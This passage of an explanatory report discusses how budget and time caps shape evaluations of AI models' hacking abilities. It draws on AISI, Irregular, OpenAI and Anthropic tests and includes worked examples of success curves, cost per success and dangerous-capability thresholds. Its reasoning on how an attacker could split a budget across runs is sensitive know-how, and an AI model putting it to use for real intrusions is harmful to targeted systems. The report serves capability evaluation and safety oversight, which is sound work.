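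The cap would have to be very large to rule out slowness as the cause. GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost 2.6 times as much. If Sol's time and cost exceeded GPT-6 Astra's by the same factors, a typical success would take about 118 hours and cost about $1,100. A budget that let both Astra models finish comfortably could still have stopped Sol before it was halfway through.

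Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports other tests in which GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that Sol did not identify. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token for both models. The flaws Sol missed make a real gap in ability more likely, but its higher cost per success means that a shared cap would hold it back more.

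The number of attempts also matters, because if Sol had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate with that budget could still be as high as 26%. AISI treats the Astra results as a minimum for those models, and without a record of how Sol's runs ended, Sol's score of zero is also only a minimum.

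## Setting the size of the cap and reporting the result

An evaluator has to decide what the score is for before choosing a cap. A cap that works for comparing two models may be far too small to show the most either can do. A cap large enough to show their full ability may exceed what a real attacker would spend.

### Matching the cap to the question

To compare models or track progress over several years, evaluators need to give every model the same cap and rules. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a large shared range, because newer models often outperform older ones only near the top of that range. Evaluators can set the largest cap they can afford for every model and read the results at smaller budgets from the same runs. Readers can then compare two models at 2.5 million tokens, to continue an older series, and again at 50 million.

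To estimate what a particular attacker could do, it is better to start from the attacker's budget. At the median costs that Help Net Security gives for Zero Energy, an attacker willing to spend $500 on one target could pay for almost three runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, but only one by GPT-6 Astra.

The attacker can also choose to split the money between several runs. In the ten-run example, the agent solved the puzzle in 20% of runs within 25 turns, 30% within 50 and 50% within 100. An attacker who can afford 100 turns has a 50% chance of success with one long run. If runs are independent, the chance is 51% with two runs of 50 turns and 59% with four runs of 25 (1 − 0.8⁴). An evaluator who tested only one long run would therefore underestimate this attacker. On a real network, however, each new attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

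McFadyen and colleagues measured the same trade-off outside hacking. On TerminalBench, a single run of 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of ten 1-million-token runs succeeded 72.0% of the time. The short runs did better only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from restarting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The analysis did not include the hacking tasks, so an evaluator would have to check how best to divide the budget for them.

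To find the most a model can do, the evaluator needs the largest budget available, several runs per task, a good scaffold and no safeguards. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI noted that better scaffolding or a human steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results.

### A pilot before the full test

An evaluator can't know in advance where a new model's success curve will flatten, but a small pilot with a very large cap gives a first estimate. The steps below use an invented example with 71 CTF tasks and five runs of each, the same size as AISI's suite.

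1. Run a pilot. The evaluator picks ten tasks, from the shortest to the longest, and runs each five times with a cap of 100 million tokens. A pilot with only short tasks would flatten too early.
2. Draw the curve. Of the 50 pilot runs, 22 succeed within 10 million tokens, 27 within 25 million and 30 within 50 million. Six give up, and the other 14 continue to 100 million without success.
3. Choose the cap. The last doubling added nothing, so the evaluator picks 50 million for the other 61 tasks. If 28% of those 305 runs are also unfinished at 50 million, stopping there saves about $5,100 at the price per token of AISI's most expensive runs.
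4. Run the rest. If the agents can't see the cap, the first 50 million tokens of each pilot run count toward the same curve.
5. Check the slope. Over all 355 runs, 192 succeed within 25 million tokens and 206 within 50 million. That is a slope of 13 percentage points per tenfold increase, far above the 1-point convention for weak growth, so the evaluator extends some of the cut-off runs.

The pilot was misleading here. Even if 14 unfinished runs all fail, the true success rate of such runs could be as high as 19%, and the uncertainty is greater because the runs came from only ten tasks. A pilot is enough to choose a cap, but not to show that the cap is sufficient.

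An evaluator can estimate the effect of a higher cap without resuming every cut-off run. Suppose the token cap stopped 82 runs outside the pilot, and the evaluator resumes a random 25 of them with a new cap of 100 million tokens. If four succeed, about 13 of the 82 would probably have succeeded under the new cap, which would raise the overall success rate from 58% to about 62%. Because the sample is so small, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 66%.

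The evaluator should write down the rule for extending runs before seeing any results, and apply it to every model. Otherwise a model that someone expected to do well may get more budget than the others, and its lead will partly reflect the extra budget.

### AISI's minimum informative budget

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets". The idea is to check whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more computation. If a model can solve 40 tasks with 10 million tokens, 49 with 50 million and the same 49 with 100 million, a budget of about 50 million would be informative for that model and that set of tasks, though a newer model might need more.

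This check shows which tasks a model can solve but doesn't measure how often it solves them. The success rate on those 49 tasks could keep rising after the number of tasks solved has leveled off. That rise would matter for estimating an attacker's chances, though it might not matter for deciding whether the model can do a task at all.

Scores can also stay flat as the budget grows and then rise. On The Last Ones, an evaluator who compared complete solutions at 10 and 20 million tokens would have found none at either budget and might have concluded that 10 million was enough. One safeguard is to require that the budget also exceed the estimated minimum for the longest task in the test.

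Predicting the results of long runs from short ones would take less compute than doing the long runs. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it. The simplest approach is to plot the score against tokens on a log scale and extend the curve in a straight line. If a model scores 20% at 2.5 million tokens and 30% at 10 million, it gains 5 points per doubling, so the line predicts about 42% at 50 million. But the remaining tasks may all be too hard for the model, or many of them may need just over 10 million tokens, and the short runs would give the same scores in both cases.

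Older models' curves don't reliably predict a new model's curve either. On the CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with the budget at which its success rate first passed 5%. Newer models tended to pass 5% at smaller budgets, but the rank correlation was only −0.36. Release date correlated much more strongly with how steeply the curve rose after that point. Two models could therefore have similar success rates at small budgets but very different ones at large budgets.

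Evaluators can test a forecasting method on long runs they already have. They would hide everything after 10 million tokens, predict the score at 50 million, and compare the prediction with the actual score. A method that works on several past models may fail on the next one, so evaluators still need a few long runs.

### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which AISI explains is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $20 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50.

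AISI expects the cost per success to be high under a very small cap, because few runs succeed, and to fall as the cap grows. It should rise again once the extra budget goes mainly to runs that have made a fatal error or met a problem they can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests looking for the cap with the lowest cost per success to estimate ability without overspending.

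The ten-run example shows a problem with that advice. The table counts each turn as one unit of cost.

| Cap | Successes in ten runs | Total turns used | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 turns | 2 | 237 | 119 |
| 40 turns | 3 | 347 | 116 |
| 50 turns | 3 | 407 | 136 |
| 100 turns | 5 | 672 | 134 |
| 200 turns, if no other run succeeds | 5 | 1,072 | 214 |
| 200 turns, if one more succeeds at turn 150 | 6 | 1,022 | 170 |

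If the evaluator had looked only at caps of 50, 100 and 200 turns, the lowest point would seem to be 100. With more caps in the table, the lowest point is 40, where the agent succeeds in only 30% of runs. An evaluator who capped runs at 40 turns would miss the solutions at turns 70 and 95.

In the last row, a larger cap reveals another success and raises the score to 60%, but the average number of turns per success also rises, from 134 to 170. The extra success took 350 more turns across the four unfinished runs, well above the previous average. The average falls only when new successes take fewer turns than the earlier ones did on average. Its lowest point therefore shows which cap uses turns most efficiently, not the limit of the model's ability.

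The dip also depends on the unit. If each turn adds 500 new tokens, the runs in this example use about 0.4 million tokens per success with a cap of 12 turns and 2.9 million with a cap of 100. The cap with the fewest tokens per success would therefore be one that allows only one success in ten runs.

The low point is still useful for an attacker who can pick among many targets. For an attacker who wants a particular target, cost per success on that kind of task matters more than an average over a whole suite, because easy tasks can lower the average even when some tasks are expensive. Some of Irregular's harder tasks cost close to $100 a run, about ten times AISI's average. If an agent solved one of those in one run out of five, each success would cost about $500. If it never succeeded, there would be no cost per success, and evaluators could report only the amount spent.

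These figures go out of date quickly because prices change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached input price is 60% lower. Its median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the full input price of $8 per million, those tokens would have cost at least $585, so most of them were probably cached. If AISI paid list prices, the same run would have cost about $240 at GPT-6 Astra's rates. The price cut would then explain over a quarter of the gap between $168 and GPT-6 Astra's median of $429. A report that gives a cost should therefore also give the date, the token prices and whether caching was on.

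### What published tests disclose

Readers often can't tell which cap was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources, including benchmark papers, company announcements, leaderboards and system cards, which are the reports companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Setting | Sources that did not report it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | 57 | 93% |
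| Cost cap | 57 | 93% |
| Time limit | 47 | 77% |
| Token budget | 42 | 69% |
| Number of runs per task | 34 | 56% |
| Number of submissions per run | 28 | 46% |

Only six entries cover hacking tests, and all six describe AISI's own work, so the percentages don't show how often hacking tests in general omit their caps. Three of the six give a token budget, and none gives a turn cap or time limit.

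When a report gives no turn cap, the evaluator may have set none or may have failed to report it. Reports can avoid this ambiguity by writing "none" when there was no cap, as the TerminalBench paper does for tokens. They should also distinguish cost limits from observed costs. The survey lists a $60 cost cap for AISI's study with Irregular, but AISI says that every run cost less than $60, not that runs were stopped at that amount.

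Disclosure can vary even within one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes four tests in which Mythos 5.1 tried to turn software flaws into working attacks:

| Test | Stated limit per run | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | 222 full successes in 410 runs |
| ExploitGym | 2 hours and 6 hours | Separate results for each limit |
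| Firefox 147 | None stated | 245 full successes in 250 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | None stated | Top score on 17 targets, from a set of about 830 |

The unreported cap hardly matters for Firefox 147, because a larger cap could have added at most five successes. It matters much more for OSS-Fuzz, where the model missed the top score on nearly all targets and readers can't tell whether it gave up, ran out of budget or finished with a lower score.

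The ExploitGym results are more informative because the two time limits give two points on a success curve. ExploitBench is useful in a different way, because Anthropic ran every task twice under different rules. In one version, the agent made a single uninterrupted attempt and could stop at any point. In the other, the scaffold told it to keep trying if it stopped before turn 300 without full success. With that prompt, the average number of stages completed rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16, though some of the difference could be chance.

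If the scaffold repeated the prompt whenever the agent stopped, nearly all failures in the second group must have reached the 300-turn cap. Readers could then estimate the share of cut-off runs from the number of full successes in that group, but Anthropic gives only the combined total for both groups.

The survey includes only one Google system card, for the older model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and covers only its software engineering tests. The survey found no token, turn or time limit for either of the two benchmarks.

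### When a score decides how dangerous a model is

These omissions matter most when a company uses test results to choose its safeguards. Several AI companies have written policies that define levels of dangerous ability and require stronger precautions at each level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for its upcoming Astra model.

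A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for such a model even when only its own staff use it. The company encrypted copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored all its work with tools. The commentator thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since placed both of those newer models at the same level.

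A cap that is too small can delay a decision like this. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 20% of a set of hard tasks. AISI's illustrative model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the tokens, it passes 20% at about 14 million. With any smaller cap, the company would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

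An attacker could afford the larger budget in this illustration. AISI's most expensive runs cost close to $60. Even if every run cost $60, a success would cost $200 on average at a 30% success rate.

In such decisions, a score above the threshold counts even if the cap was small, because raising the cap can't lower the success rate. But a score below the threshold is reassuring only if few runs hit the cap. If 5% of runs succeed and the cap stops another 60%, the rate without a cap could be anywhere from 5% to 65%, so a company can't rule out 20%. If the cap stops only 8%, the rate is at most 13%, and the company can reasonably say that the model falls below the threshold in this setup, after allowing for the number of runs.

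Anthropic uses two tiers to classify models by hacking ability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2 but had not yet shown novel offensive ability.

That last finding depends partly on how long the tests ran. The longest time limit Anthropic states for its hacking tests is six hours. On Zero Energy, where AISI saw models devise new techniques, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a six-hour limit would have stopped at least half of its successful runs. That result comes from a different model on a different kind of test, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 belongs in Tier 2. But not seeing new methods within six hours is weak evidence that a model can't develop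 them. Anthropic added safeguards to the public version despite the Tier 1 rating, which reduces the harm if the rating is too low.

Companies also need to say what result would change their decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's newer models, thezvi asks what higher biology score would have triggered the next threshold. A threshold for hacking needs both a score and a budget, such as success on 20% of tasks for no more than $100 per run. A company that sets the budget in dollars has to repeat the test when prices fall.

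### A model results statement

The table below reports the invented 71-task test so that readers can judge the cap for themselves. It shows performance over a range of budgets and documents the rules on submissions and feedback, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate the most the model can do with up to 50 million tokens per run |
| Tasks and runs | 71 CTF tasks, five runs each, 355 in total |
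| Setup | Model version and scaffold named; safeguards off; compaction at 130,000 tokens; agents learned whether each flag was correct and could not see the caps |
| Caps on a run | 50 million tokens, counting all input, output and reasoning; 48 hours; no cap on turns, tool calls, cost or submissions |
| Limits inside a run | 30 minutes per command |
| How runs ended | Solved: 206 (58%). Token cap: 96 (27%). Time limit: 4 (1%). Gave up: 46 (13%). Refused: 3 (1%) |
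| Faults | Two runs lost to server failures and repeated; not included above |
| Success curve | 29% at 2.5 million tokens, 45% at 10 million, 54% at 25 million, 58% at 50 million |
| Slope at the cap | 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens |
| Is the score a lower bound? | Yes. Without the caps, the success rate in these runs would be between 58% and 86% |
| Longer runs | Pilot: none of 14 cut-off runs succeeded by 100 million tokens. Random sample of the other 82: 4 of 25 did |
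| Cost | $11 per run on average and $19 per success up to the 50-million-token cap, at December 2026 prices with caching |

The evaluator needs to count the runs cut off by each cap separately. If the time limit had stopped 96 runs and the token cap only four, the evaluator could learn little from the same curve about the value of more tokens, and would need to allow more hours instead.

The answer on the lower bound would also change if the caps had stopped only four runs in total. Removing them could then have raised the score by about one point at most, so the evaluator could write "yes, by at most one point in this setup". The evaluator still wouldn't know what the model could do with a better scaffold.

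Most readers will see only the headline score, so the sentence that gives the score has to include the main qualification. For this test, that sentence could be: "The model solved the task in 58% of runs with up to 50 million tokens each, but 28% of runs hit a limit and the success rate was still rising, so 58% is a lower bound."
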